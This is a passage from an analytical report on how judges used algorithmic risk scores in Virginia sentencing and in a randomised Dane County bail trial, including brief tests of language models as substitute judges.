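People just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to be behind bars. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac estimate that their sentences were also about 1.75 months longer, against an average of just under 11 months. This jump at the cutoff shows that judges, or the lawyers bargaining in their courts, were responding to the tick.

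Judges also responded to the scores outside borderline cases. People sentenced before the launch had no score, so Stevenson and Doleac estimated one from their age, offence and criminal record. In the draft, sentences after the launch rose by about 10 percent for the fifth of defendants with the highest estimated scores and fell by about 7 percent for the fifth with the lowest, both relative to the middle fifth.

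### Why the total did not move

A jump at the cutoff shows that two groups received different treatment, but not which group's treatment had changed. Low scorers might have gained leniency, high scorers might have lost it, or both. To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared sentencing in the two years before the launch with the two years after it. Other things could have changed over those years, so they used felony defendants who were not eligible for a score as a comparison group:

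effect = (eligible after − eligible before) − (ineligible after − ineligible before)

The second bracket removes any change that affected all felony sentencing. The method assumes that the two groups' sentences would have moved in parallel without the tool. This can't be proved, but their sentences had not been drifting apart before 2002, and the mix of cases barely changed afterwards. The published estimates follow.

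| Outcome for eligible defendants | Estimated effect of the tool | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +1.0 point | −0.7 to +2.7 |
| Sentence length | +4% | −0.4% to +9% |
| New felony conviction within 3 years of sentencing | +0.8 points | −0.3 to +1.9 |
| New felony charge within 3 years of sentencing | +0.6 points | −1.0 to +2.2 |
| New felony conviction within 3 years of release | +1.6 points | +0.4 to +2.7 |

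Nothing in the table suggests that the tool saved prison space or reduced crime. The last row suggests some harm, but it is one of many measures that Stevenson and Doleac tried, and new charges counted from release did not rise significantly. The draft reported a statistically significant one-point rise in new convictions within three years of sentencing and weak signs that new charges fell over five to seven years, but neither result remained in the published version.

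A hypothetical court shows how a tool can change individual sentences without changing the total.

| | Defendants | Jailed before the tool | Jailed after the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low score (box ticked) | 40 | 30 | 27 |
| High score (box empty) | 60 | 45 | 48 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 75 |

The judges in this court used to jail 75 percent of both groups. Now they jail 67.5 percent of low scorers and 80 percent of high scorers. The groups now differ by 12.5 points, but the jail holds as many people as before.

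Virginia's legislature had not planned for what the second row shows. An empty box did not change the guideline sentence, so under the rules the tool could only make sentences more lenient, but judges seem to have treated an empty box as a warning.

Virginia's separate tool for sex offenders could only raise the top of the recommended range. Stevenson and Doleac report in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessment at Sentencing* that sentences for sexual assault rose sharply, but sentences for rape fell. Several judges offered them a possible explanation: a judge who spares someone who then reoffends may face a public outcry, and a low score helps the judge defend the decision. If so, a low score can make judges more lenient even if they learn nothing about risk from it.

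Moving jail places from low scorers to high scorers should still have reduced crime a little, but probably too little to detect. Suppose the tool moved three jail places per 100 defendants from the lowest-scoring tenth to the highest-scoring tenth. Among people who avoided incarceration, reoffending in those two groups differed by about 14 percentage points. Even if jail stopped all offending for three years, there would be only 3 × 0.14, or about 0.4, fewer reoffenders per 100 defendants, which is well within the margin of error on new convictions of about 1.1 points either way. So the evaluation is good evidence against a large fall in crime, but it provides little evidence on whether a much bigger shift in who goes to jail would have worked.

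### Whom judges spared

To learn why judges overrode the model, Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants with the same risk score and guideline sentence to see which of them avoided jail or prison. Among people with a ticked box, 44 percent avoided it, compared with 16 percent of people with an empty box. That 16 percent are the lenient overrides.

Youth was the clearest influence. In both groups, defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to be spared than older defendants with the same score. In the published version, which measures sentence length instead, young defendants' sentences were about 23 percent shorter after adjusting for score, guideline sentence, judge and other personal characteristics.

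This leniency went against the original instrument, which gave 13 points for being under 30 but only nine for having served five or more adult terms behind bars. An offender in his late teens with a clean record could therefore look riskier than a middle-aged one who had been to prison many times. This may be a sound forecast, because offending falls steeply with age, but using it to guide punishment reverses a long tradition in which courts treat the young as less to blame. Every American state has a separate justice system for minors, and several also have special provisions for offenders in their late teens or early twenties.

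The tool led judges to sentence young defendants more harshly, though they moved only part of the way towards what its points implied. After the launch, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew by about 12 percent relative to the same group.

Judges were also more lenient to women, who already tended to score lower. In the draft, they were lenient more often to high scorers who were unemployed, even though unemployment added to the score at the time. Most of that difference disappeared once Stevenson and Doleac accounted for age, gender and race.

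Race had the opposite effect. Among high scorers, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare Black defendants than white defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. Among low scorers, the difference was half as large and could have been due to chance. This pattern is the reverse of the one Ho found.

Statewide, the tool did not measurably change the racial gap in sentences, although the draft could not rule out an increase of up to 12 percent in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Judges varied in how much they used the score, so the draft looked separately at those whose sentences jumped most at the cutoff. In their courts, Black defendants' sentences grew by about 17 percent relative to white defendants' after the launch. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and these judges also overrode high scores more often for white defendants.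 Reoffending did not fall in these courts either. The grouping is rough, because the size of a judge's jump at the cutoff is partly due to chance, and judges who rely on a score may be unusual in other ways.

### How often judges follow the recommendation now

Judges' interest in the tool seems to have faded quickly. The jump in sentences at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods Stevenson and Doleac could not distinguish it from zero. The share of low scorers who avoided jail or prison fell from 45–50 percent in the early years to 35–40 percent by the mid-2010s. Training and novelty may have increased use at the start, or judges may have tried the tool and learned little from it.

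*Judging Risk*, by the law professors Brandon Garrett and John Monahan, surveyed Virginia's judges about the state's risk assessment. A strong majority agreed that sentencing should take the risk of reoffending into account, but many did not want a formula to measure it. Only half said that they always or almost always considered the score, and 38 percent relied mainly on their own experience. One judge paid the worksheets little attention and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Some were not fully aware that the risk assessment was available, which Garrett and Monahan found unsurprising because judges received almost no training on it.

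The sentencing data support the judges' complaint about a lack of alternatives to imprisonment. Courts in places with more behavioural health services, such as treatment for addiction or mental illness, tended to use alternative sentences more often. This is only a correlation, and those places may differ in other ways. But it suggests that some harsh overrides occur because the county lacks a programme the judge would like to order, such as drug treatment, rather than because of the judge's view of the defendant's risk or what the defendant deserves.

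The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* (2025) gives the latest figures on how often judges follow the recommendation. In the year to June 2025, 4,225 people were assessed and 49 percent of them received the lenient recommendation. Judges gave 49.3 percent of that group an alternative sentence. For every 100 people assessed, judges accepted about 24 lenient recommendations and rejected about 25, compared with 19 accepted and 27 rejected in 2016.

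It is too early to call this a revival. Drug cases made up nearly three-quarters of the people assessed in 2025, compared with about half of eligible defendants in 2001, and judges may find it easier to send a drug user to treatment than a thief. Since 2013 Virginia has also used separate versions of the instrument for drug offenders and for larceny and fraud offenders. And in about a third of these cases the alternative to prison was a jail term of under 12 months.

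The Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission also reports a much higher figure, a "concurrence" rate of 88 percent among people assessed for risk, but this mostly measures agreement with the sentencing guidelines rather than with the tool. When the tool recommends an alternative sentence, the commission counts the judge as concurring even if the judge overrides the recommendation and orders the ordinary term of incarceration.

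Many of today's low scorers would probably have received an alternative to jail or prison without the tool, so even the number of accepted recommendations does not measure what the tool achieved. Today 24 in 100 offenders are recommended for an alternative and receive one, close to the legislature's original goal of diverting 25 percent of these offenders. But in the year to June 2001, before the statewide launch, 22 percent of eligible defendants already avoided jail and prison. The 24 and 22 percent figures measure slightly different things.

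### What full compliance would have done

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated a version of substitution, in which every low scorer automatically received the recommended alternative. They replaced the actual sentences with simulated ones and repeated the before-and-after comparison. The result depends on whether low scorers facing prison go free or serve a shorter term in jail, and on what happens to high scorers, for whom the tool recommends nothing beyond the ordinary guidelines.

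| Sentences for low scorers | Sentences for high scorers | Change in incarceration, all eligible defendants | Change for under-23s relative to older defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incarceration | As the judge ordered | −19 points | +12 points |
| No incarceration if facing jail; 12 months in jail if facing prison | As the judge ordered | −7 points | +8 points |
| No incarceration if facing jail; 12 months in jail if facing prison | Average for people with the same score and guideline sentence | +5 points | +11 points |
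| No incarceration | Average for people with the same score and guideline sentence | −7 points | +16 points |
| *What actually happened* | *As the judge ordered* | *+1 point* | *+4 points* |

Incarceration rises in the third row because the simulation uses average sentences. If four of five similar high scorers go to jail and a judge spares the fifth, their average sentence is still above zero, so all five count as incarcerated. In effect, the simulation removes lenient overrides. The simulation in the first row removes only harsh overrides of low scorers, and it produces by far the largest saving.

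The disadvantage to young people also differs between rows. In the first row, nobody goes to jail who actually avoided it. The age gap widens because most low scorers are older, so older defendants receive most of the new leniency. In the fourth row, young high scorers lose the leniency that judges had shown them. About 27 percent of eligible defendants were under 23, so the two columns together imply that incarceration would rise by roughly 4 percentage points for the young and fall by about 12 for everyone else. In the published abstract, Stevenson and Doleac say that strict adherence would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for youth.

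The effect on racial gaps was less clear. Across the four versions, the change in Black defendants' chance of incarceration relative to white defendants' ranged from −2 to +3 points, and none was clearly different from zero. The draft had reported a significant increase of nearly 4 points, with the caveat that the result depended on the simulation's definition of compliance.

All four versions assume that prosecutors and judges would not adapt, but they very likely would. When Virginia introduced the tool, judges sentenced high scorers more harshly, although they didn't have to, and a prosecutor who knew that a low score guaranteed probation might bargain differently over the charges. The saving of 19 points is therefore better read as an upper limit than as a forecast.

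Simulating reoffending would require a further assumption. The rule determines each low scorer's sentence, but nobody knows how the people whom judges jailed would have behaved if spared. Stevenson and Doleac declined to guess in the draft, calling such inferences highly speculative. The simplest assumption is that jailed low scorers would have reoffended as often as spared ones with the same score. The gap in Ho's figures is a reason to doubt that, because the jailed group was probably riskier from the start.

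Humphries and colleagues estimated that incarceration reduces the chance of a new felony charge by about 7 percentage points over seven years. If that applied to the 19 extra people per 100 who would avoid jail or prison in the first row, roughly one or two more people would face a new charge, though the uncertainty in the estimate allows for anything from about four more to one fewer. Many people would accept that increase to keep 19 people out of jail or prison. The calculation assumes that low scorers respond to jail in the same way as felony defendants in general.

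### Mistakes, or other aims?

Judges may have overridden the model because they wrongly trusted their own forecasts, in which case Virginia lost some of the benefit of the model's better ones. Or they may have forecast risk well but pursued goals the model leaves out, such as mercy or deserved punishment. Stevenson and Doleac favour the second explanation for young defendants. They think it unlikely that judges who spare the young are simply misjudging risk, because the law so widely treats youth as a reason for leniency.

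The pattern fits their view but does not rule out error. Judges may not realise how strongly youth predicts reoffending, and they would not learn this from Virginia's form, which ranks a defendant against others without giving a probability. Some leniency may also reflect a forecast over a longer period. A judge might expect a 19-year-old to grow out of crime by 30, and be right even if the teenager steals again within the three years that the instrument covers.

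The judges' reaction to the tool gives a little evidence about why they were lenient with young defendants. If they had already known the risks and chosen mercy, a score that added points for youth should not have changed their decisions. But incarceration of young defendants rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, about a third of the 12-point increase in the first simulation. Some judges may have learned that young defendants were riskier than they had thought, or simply deferred to an official form. The leniency that remained is easier to explain as mercy, though judges who distrusted the score would have behaved the same way. Telling judges the actual reoffending rates by age in an experiment could separate these explanations.

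Stevenson and Doleac also tested whether judges were correcting the score with other information about risk. They used a random forest like the one described earlier and checked whether, among people with the same official score, judges spared those it rated as safer. They found no sign that judges did. This counts slightly against the idea that overrides improve on the forecast, but the test was weak. The random forest barely improved on the official score, so it captured little extra information about risk that judges' decisions could have reflected. It also could not include information that judges had but the worksheets did not record.

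Neither defence applies to the racial gap. The adjusted difference of about 12 percent in sentence length did not shrink when Stevenson and Doleac added a risk estimate that used race as a predictor. Recorded risk therefore does not explain the gap, and no accepted aim of punishment would justify it. The gap is the hardest part of the judges' discretion to defend, although unrecorded differences between cases might account for some of it.

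The state failed to save prison space because judges jailed more than half of the low scorers and became harsher towards high scorers. Some of those decisions may have been errors, while others may reflect deserved punishment, plea agreements or a lack of local programmes. Mercy to the young cannot explain the failure, because it reduces the number of people in prison. Someone who approves of leniency for a 19-year-old with a high score can therefore still object to jailing a 45-year-old with a low one.

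Virginia's rules make it easier for a judge to jail a low scorer than to spare a high scorer. Jailing a low scorer within the ordinary guideline range needs no written reason and helps the judge's rate of concurrence with the guidelines. Legislators have formally considered that rate since 2009 when deciding whether to reappoint judges. Sparing a high scorer facing incarceration has normally required a written reason, but Virginia relaxed this requirement in July 2021. If the judge finds that the defendant accepted responsibility, expressed remorse or gave substantial assistance, and the bottom of the guideline range is three years or less, the bottom now drops to zero. Remorse, which the risk score leaves out, has therefore become an official reason for leniency, but the guidelines have no equivalent provision for youth.

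## Dane County, Wisconsin: a randomised trial of showing the score to a judge

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the court in Madison, Dane County, gave the judge a risk score in a random half of bail hearings and withheld it in the other half. This allowed a direct test of the score's effect. In Virginia, where every judge could see the score, researchers had to infer its effect from cutoffs and before-and-after comparisons. When shown the score, the Dane County judge agreed with its recommendation slightly more often. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed part of the trial in a September 2025 article and found no measurable improvement in the judge's decisions. Following the recommendation automatically would have imposed cash bail on more people who did not need it. In the full trial, researchers found no effect on new crime, missed court dates or time in jail. None of this evidence covers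 sentencing.

### How the Public Safety Assessment works

Researchers funded by Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, finished the Public Safety Assessment in 2013. According to Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, they wanted a tool that would be informative anywhere in the United States and would not require an interview with the arrested person. The nine factors therefore come from court records, apart from age. Ben-Michael and colleagues set out the points:

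| Factor | Missing court | New crime | New violent crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior conviction | 1 | 1, or 2 for both a misdemeanour and a felony | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | – | 1, or 2 for three or more | 1, or 2 for three or more |
| Prior sentence to jail or prison | – | 2 | – |
| Missed court date in the past two years | 2, or 4 for two or more | 1, or 2 for two or more | – |
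| Missed court date before that | 1 | – | – |
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |

A conversion table turns the first two totals into scores from 1 to 6. Four or more points in the last column raise a flag for violence. Take a 21-year-old arrested for shoplifting who has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year. That person gets 4 points for missing court, which convert to a score of 4, and 7 points for new crime, which convert to a score of 5. The 2 points for violence are too few to raise the flag.

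Each county writes its own formula for turning these scores into a recommendation. In Dane County the lenient option (*A* = 0) is a signature bond, a promise to return to court with no payment in advance. The harsh option (*A* = 1) is cash bail, which the person must deposit before release. Wisconsin has no commercial bail bond industry, so a high amount may well keep someone in jail until the case ends. But some people pay cash bail, and some people with signature bonds stay in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold, so cash bail is not the same as detention.

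### The trial

Court commissioners conduct these hearings and are called judges here. Greiner and colleagues observed several sessions. The judge typically dealt with 20 to 40 people in an afternoon and spent three to seven minutes on each. The judge looked over the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the incident, then heard from a prosecutor and a public defender. The defender might mention a job, a family or long residence in the county, none of which enters the score. If the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the judge ordinarily ordered one, so the prosecutor effectively made some of the decisions in the matrix.

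In the trial described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the case number determined whether the judge received the score. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived, and staff calculated scores for every case. They gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the record behind them only if the case number was even. Prosecutors could not see or manipulate the numbers in advance, which made the assignment as good as random.

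Without the printout, a judge could still look up court records on a computer during the hearing, and the prosecutor's file usually summarised the person's criminal history. The trial therefore tested the value of adding up facts that were mostly available already and attaching a recommendation to them. This may be one reason the printout made so little difference.

### Two matrices

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases, counting only each person's first arrest during the study. Staff calculated a recommendation even when they withheld it from the judge, so there are two agreement matrices. The first covers the 943 cases in which the judge did not see the score.

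| Score withheld | Signature bond (*D* = 0) | Cash bail (*D* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Signature bond recommended (*A* = 0)** | 510 (54.1%) | 89 (9.4%) |
| **Cash bail recommended (*A* = 1)** | 195 (20.7%) | 149 (15.8%) |

The other 948 cases came with a printout.

| Score shown | Signature bond (*D* = 0) | Cash bail (*D* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| **Signature bond recommended (*A* = 0)** | 543 (57.3%) | 70 (7.4%) |
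| **Cash bail recommended (*A* = 1)** | 162 (17.1%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The judge's decision agreed with the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases when the judge could not see the recommendation, and in 75.5 percent when the judge could. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But most of the agreement in cases where the judge saw the recommendation would have occurred anyway. Ordinary courts have data only on cases of this kind.

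In both matrices, the judge was more lenient than the recommendation in about seven in ten disagreements. When the recommendation was cash bail, the judge gave a signature bond in 57 percent of cases without the printout and 48 percent with it. When the recommendation was a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15 percent of cases without the printout and 11 percent with it. These shifts almost cancelled out, and the judge ordered 705 signature bonds in each group, about three-quarters of the cases. As in Virginia, the score changed who received leniency, with little effect on the total number.

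### Comparing two error rates without knowing either

More agreement is an improvement only if the recommendations were better than the decisions they replaced. To test this, Ben-Michael and colleagues count false positives and false negatives by the standard set out earlier, with an arrest for a new crime as the main outcome. Because of the selective labels problem, they can't observe the false positives in either group, so nobody can calculate the judge's error rate with or without the score.

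Randomisation makes it possible to calculate the difference between the two rates. Call a person harmless if he or she would not be arrested again on a signature bond. The two groups should contain the same share of harmless people, because only the case number separated them. Each harmless person receives either a signature bond, which is a correct decision that researchers can see, or cash bail, which is a false positive that they can't. If the judge gives signature bonds to seven more harmless people in one group, there must be seven fewer false positives in that group. With *FN* for false negatives and *TN* for signature bonds given to harmless people:

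errors(score shown) − errors(score withheld) = [*FN*(shown) − *FN*(withheld)] − [*TN*(shown) − *TN*(withheld)]

Every term on the right is an observed count. Imai and colleagues published these counts from a slightly earlier version of the data, so they illustrate the method but don't exactly reproduce the later estimates. The table converts the counts to rates per 1,000 cases and shows results for two guesses about how many people are harmless.

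| Per 1,000 cases | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime (false negative) | 224 | 213 |
| Signature bond, no new crime (correct) | 524 | 531 |
| Cash bail | 252 | 256 |
| False positives if 600 people are harmless | 76 | 69 |
| *Total errors in that case* | *300* | *282* |
| False positives if 700 people are harmless | 176 | 169 |
| *Total errors in that case* | *400* | *382* |

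The guess changes both totals by 100 but leaves the difference at 18. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. The approximate 95 percent interval runs from 90 fewer errors with the score to 55 more.

The published analysis adjusts for age, race, gender, criminal history and the scores. This makes the estimate more precise, but it is not needed to correct bias because the trial was randomised. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in total errors, false negatives or false positives, whether they counted new crimes, new violent crimes or missed court dates.

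They describe these estimates as relatively precise, but the trial could have missed an effect that mattered. Showing the score produced about 56 extra agreements per 1,000 cases. If every one had corrected a mistake, the judge would have made 56 fewer errors, which is well inside the interval above, while 56 more errors, the result if every one had introduced a mistake, would be right at its edge. The published adjustment should narrow the range somewhat. Still, "no significant improvement" is compatible with a score that usually corrected the judge the few times it changed the judge's mind.

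The method also assumes that the printout affects people's behaviour only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail, which is open to doubt. Defendants sometimes heard about the score, though that probably changes little. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* quotes a Dane County commissioner saying in court, "I'll order a signature bond and go along with the Public Safety Assessment." Supervision is a more serious concern. Greiner and colleagues report that when a judge referred someone for supervision without setting the level, the county's pretrial office used the level recommended on the printout if there was one, and its own judgment if there was not. Two people with identical signature bonds could therefore have been supervised differently, and perhaps behaved differently, just because of their case numbers.

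### Did the judge override the right recommendations?

The judge departed from fewer recommendations of cash bail when shown the score. If the judge had given up only the mistaken departures, false negatives would have fallen in these cases while the number of harmless people given signature bonds held steady. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant evidence of this pattern. They also found no sign that the judge became better at choosing when to impose cash bail in cases where the recommendation was a signature bond.

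This tests whether seeing the score makes a judge better at deciding when to depart from it. It does not measure whether correct overrides outnumber wrong ones, which depends on how the recommendation would have performed alone.

Imai and colleagues had earlier divided defendants more finely, into three groups. Safe defendants would stay out of trouble whatever the judge decided, risky ones would get into trouble regardless, and preventable ones would do so only after a lenient decision. A helpful score would make judges harsher towards the preventable group and more lenient towards the safe one, but they found little overall effect on any group. There were hints that the printout made the judge more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards risky men, which would widen an existing gender gap even though the score ignores gender. They found no substantial effect on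 racial differences. Sorting defendants this way assumes that the researchers know everything relevant that the judge knew. Because the judge had also heard about jobs and families, which the researchers had not, they tested how far their results depended on that assumption.

### Why the recommendation alone can only be bounded

Researchers know what the recommendation would have been in every case, although no group in the trial had it imposed automatically. They can therefore compare it with the judge's decisions by looking only at cases where the two differ, since the errors are the same whenever they agree.

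The judge and the recommendation disagreed in 284 of the 943 cases without a printout. In 195 of them, the judge ordered a signature bond and the recommendation was cash bail, so the researchers could see who was arrested again. In the other 89, the judge ordered cash bail, and nobody knows how those people would have behaved on a signature bond. At best, researchers can calculate the result twice, assuming first that none of the 89 would have been arrested and then that all of them would have been.

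Suppose, purely for illustration, that 65 of the 195 were arrested again and 130 were not.

| Errors by the recommendation alone, compared with the judge | If none of the 89 would be arrested | If all 89 would be arrested |
|---|---|---|
| False positives | 130 − 89 = 41 more | 130 more |
| False negatives | 65 fewer | 89 − 65 = 24 more |
| Total errors | 24 fewer | 154 more |

The recommendation produces more false positives than the judge at both extremes, so this conclusion doesn't depend on any assumption about the 89. In total, the recommendation could produce slightly fewer errors than the judge or many more.

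The second group of cases narrows the range. Among people with a recommended signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail on only 70 when the score was visible, so fewer outcomes are unknown. Because the two groups contain the same mix of people, results from one group limit what could be true in the other. In the raw counts, the range for total errors shrinks from about 19 percentage points to 15 or less.

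The comparison then depends on *c*, the weight given to a false positive relative to a false negative. In the example's column most favourable to the recommendation, the recommendation's weighted errors exceed the judge's by 41*c* − 65, which is positive once *c* is above about 1.6. Above that value, the judge is better whatever the truth about the 89. In the other column, the recommendation has more errors of both kinds, so no value of *c* could establish that it is better than the judge.

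### The judge against the recommendation

The real results follow the same pattern. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendation alone produced substantially more false positives, with no significant difference in false negatives. They tried every cost ratio from 0.01 to 100. An earlier version of their paper gives the results for all three outcomes.

| Outcome | The judge without the score is clearly better when one false positive counts for at least |
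|---|---|
| Missed court date | 1.63 false negatives |
| New crime | 1.78 false negatives |
| New violent crime | 0.35 false negatives |

The recommendation was not clearly better than the judge at any ratio. Below the thresholds, the data did not show which was better. Among white defendants, and separately among women, the comparison was inconclusive at every ratio for both missed court dates and new crime. For non-white defendants, the recommendation alone also made significantly more errors in total than the judge, even with both kinds of error weighted equally. The results were similar when the recommendation was compared with the judge who had seen the score.

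The evidence that the algorithm is less accurate than the judge is strong for false positives (needless cash bail) but weaker for total errors. If both types of error count equally, these data don't show whether the algorithm or the judge is better at handling missed court dates or new crime. Many people think needless cash bail is the worse error, at least compared with a missed hearing, because the person has not been convicted and may lose a job while in jail. Others would consider a new crime with a victim worse than needless bail.

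Missed court dates are the fairest of the three tests. Wisconsin law limits bail to the amount necessary to bring the defendant back to court, and Greiner and colleagues report that commissioners chose between signature bonds and cash bail mainly on that basis. A judge may order a signature bond because they correctly expect someone to attend the next hearing, but the main published analysis counts that decision as a false negative if the person is then arrested for shoplifting.

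The low threshold for violent crime is weaker evidence for the judge than it appears, because much of it results from how few people were arrested for a new violent crime. Only about 5 percent were, so by this standard almost any cash bail is a false positive, and the side with more cash bail will do worse. The recommendation was cash bail in 36 percent of the 1,891 cases, while the judge ordered it in 25 percent.

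This difference in severity affects the other comparisons too. The judge may have done better by identifying risky people more accurately, or simply by using a more lenient cutoff. Imai and colleagues concluded that the recommendations may be unnecessarily severe unless the county considers new crimes and missed hearings sufficiently serious. If the recommendations are too severe, the county could fix the problem by rewriting its formula, without relying on the judge's discretion. A cleaner test would adjust the cutoff so that the formula recommended cash bail for 25 percent of people, then compare that group with the 25 percent the judge chose. The same bounds would work for that comparison.

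The results also do not show that the judge's own use of cash bail was sound. If both errors count equally, imposing cash bail on a group reduces errors only when more than half of the group would otherwise be arrested again. About 30 percent of the people to whom the judge gave signature bonds were arrested again. Unless the people who got cash bail were far riskier than that, giving everyone a signature bond would have led to fewer errors than the judge made.

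### Rules for when to show or follow the score

A score that does not help on average might still help in some cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore used the trial data to search for two rules, one for when to show the judge the score and another for when to follow the recommendation instead of the judge. Each rule could depend only on the two six-point scores and the violence flag, and it had to be consistent as risk rose. For example, a rule that showed the score for a moderately risky person also had to show it for a riskier one. They also tried the reverse, where a rule that showed the score for one person had to show it for anyone less risky.

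It is straightforward to choose when to show the judge the score, because the trial reveals the difference in errors with and without it for each kind of case. Deciding when to follow the score is harder because some outcomes are unknown. The researchers therefore used a cautious criterion, replacing the judge's decision only where the recommendation would do better even if every unknown outcome went against it.

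For new crime, both rules used the score only when the violence flag was up and the other two scores were fairly high. In the vast majority of cases, they left the judge to decide alone. The rule for when to show the score reduced errors by only 1 percentage point compared with never showing it, and the rule for when to follow the score reduced them by about 0.4 points in the worst case.

The earlier version shows that even this modest advice depends on which outcome the county wants to prevent. The figures are percentage-point reductions in total errors compared with never showing the score.

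| Outcome | Rule that shows the score above some level of risk | Rule that shows it below some level of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court date | 0.12 | 3.18 |
| New crime | 1.01 | 0.85 |
| New violent crime | 0.08 | 2.25 |

The two kinds of rule are nearly equal for new crime. For missed court dates, the main concern in setting bail, the larger gain comes from showing the score for lower-risk people, which contradicts the advice to show it only in extreme cases. These gains were measured on the same data used to select the rules, so they would probably be smaller on new cases. A county should test either pattern again before basing a policy on it.

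### Language models as judges

The Public Safety Assessment is simple arithmetic, so Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried a language model in the judge's place. They used Llama 3, an open model from 2024 that is now far behind the best systems. They instructed it to act as a judge in Dane County and weigh the risk of unnecessary incarceration against the risks of missed hearings, new crime and new violent crime. They then listed the facts the Public Safety Assessment uses and asked for a yes-or-no decision on cash bail, with an explanation.

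Under the same bounds, Llama 3 would have imposed cash bail needlessly far more often than the judge in every racial and gender group. False negatives generally did not differ significantly. In the earlier version, the model's total errors were also higher.

This is weak evidence about what a current model would do. A better model might interpret the instructions differently, and even the same one might have been less harsh if the researchers had told it how often Dane County uses cash bail. They could also have asked for a probability and set the cutoff themselves. But a better model may not do much better with so few facts. In Virginia, a flexible machine-learning method barely improved on the simple score, even with many additional facts from the court worksheets. A language model's main advantage over a point system is that it can use the police officer's account and the lawyers' arguments,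 but the researchers gave Llama 3 neither.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, on legal reasoning instead of prediction. They gave it a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as students had done in the same experiment. The judges were swayed by sympathy and not by precedent.

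In an appeal on a point of law, sympathy is irrelevant and GPT-4o's answer is the correct one. Sentencing is different, because a defendant's youth or remorse can be a proper reason for mercy. A model that applied rules strictly and ignored youth and remorse might sentence more consistently but leave out some of what judges should consider under the law. The appeal experiment didn't test this, because it involved no choice of sentence.

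In both experiments the language model replaced the judge. A court is more likely to use one as an adviser, and its effect would depend on when judges believed it. A fluent explanation might persuade a judge more than a number on a printout, even when the explanation is wrong. A trial with Dane County's design could test this by replacing the printout with the model's written advice in half of the cases.

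### What the full trial found

The 1,891 cases are only about 40 percent of those in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present their results as an illustration of the method, not as final findings. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final results of the whole trial after two years of follow-up.

The printout again moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent received signature bonds when the judge had the printout and 58 percent when the judge did not. Most of this difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less. In the group with printouts, 28 percent of people had a new crime, compared with 27 percent in the group without, a difference that could easily be chance. The printout also had no significant effect on violent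 crime, missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues tentatively offer two explanations. One is that the score did not separate people well in Dane County. Those with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those with low scores. The other is that bail had little effect on behaviour. They estimate that cash bail, compared with a signature bond, would prevent misbehaviour by only about 5 percent of arrested people and make no difference to the rest.

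If that estimate is right, even an excellent score could not have reduced crime much. The printout changed roughly 6 decisions in every 100. If 5 percent of the people affected responded, about 3 people in every 1,000 would behave differently, far too few for this trial to detect. The flat crime rate is therefore poor evidence about whether the judge's decisions became better or worse matched to risk, and better evidence that matching them well would have achieved little.

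The 5 percent figure also weakens the standard used to grade the judge, because that standard ignores whether a harsh decision prevents anything. On these estimates, most of the "correct" cash bail orders prevented nothing. This fits the earlier counts from Imai and colleagues, in which about 23 percent of people who received cash bail had a new crime, compared with 29 percent of those with signature bonds.

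This explanation should not apply to sentencing. A prison sentence confines people in a way that $500 of bail does not, and in Virginia incarceration clearly reduced new charges in the first year. A score that changed sentences could therefore change crime more than one that changed bail. Judges using it would also have to weigh what punishment was deserved, which Dane County's judges did not have to do. The trial also took place in a single courtroom and may reflect the habits of very few people. Ben-Michael and colleagues write that "the same human judge" decided with and without the score, although the trial's reports refer to commissioners in the plural.

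Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that Dane County would print the score for every eligible defendant in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the trial's final summary appeared. In the first year's cases, Greiner and colleagues found that the type and amount of bail varied less when the judge had the printout, which is one possible reason to keep providing it. More uniform treatment has some value even if crime stays the same, since a defendant's bail should not depend on a judge's mood. But the benefit is doubtful if the recommendations are too severe, because judges would then become more consistent by being too harsh with more defendants.

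## A mid-Atlantic city: which judges improve on the algorithm

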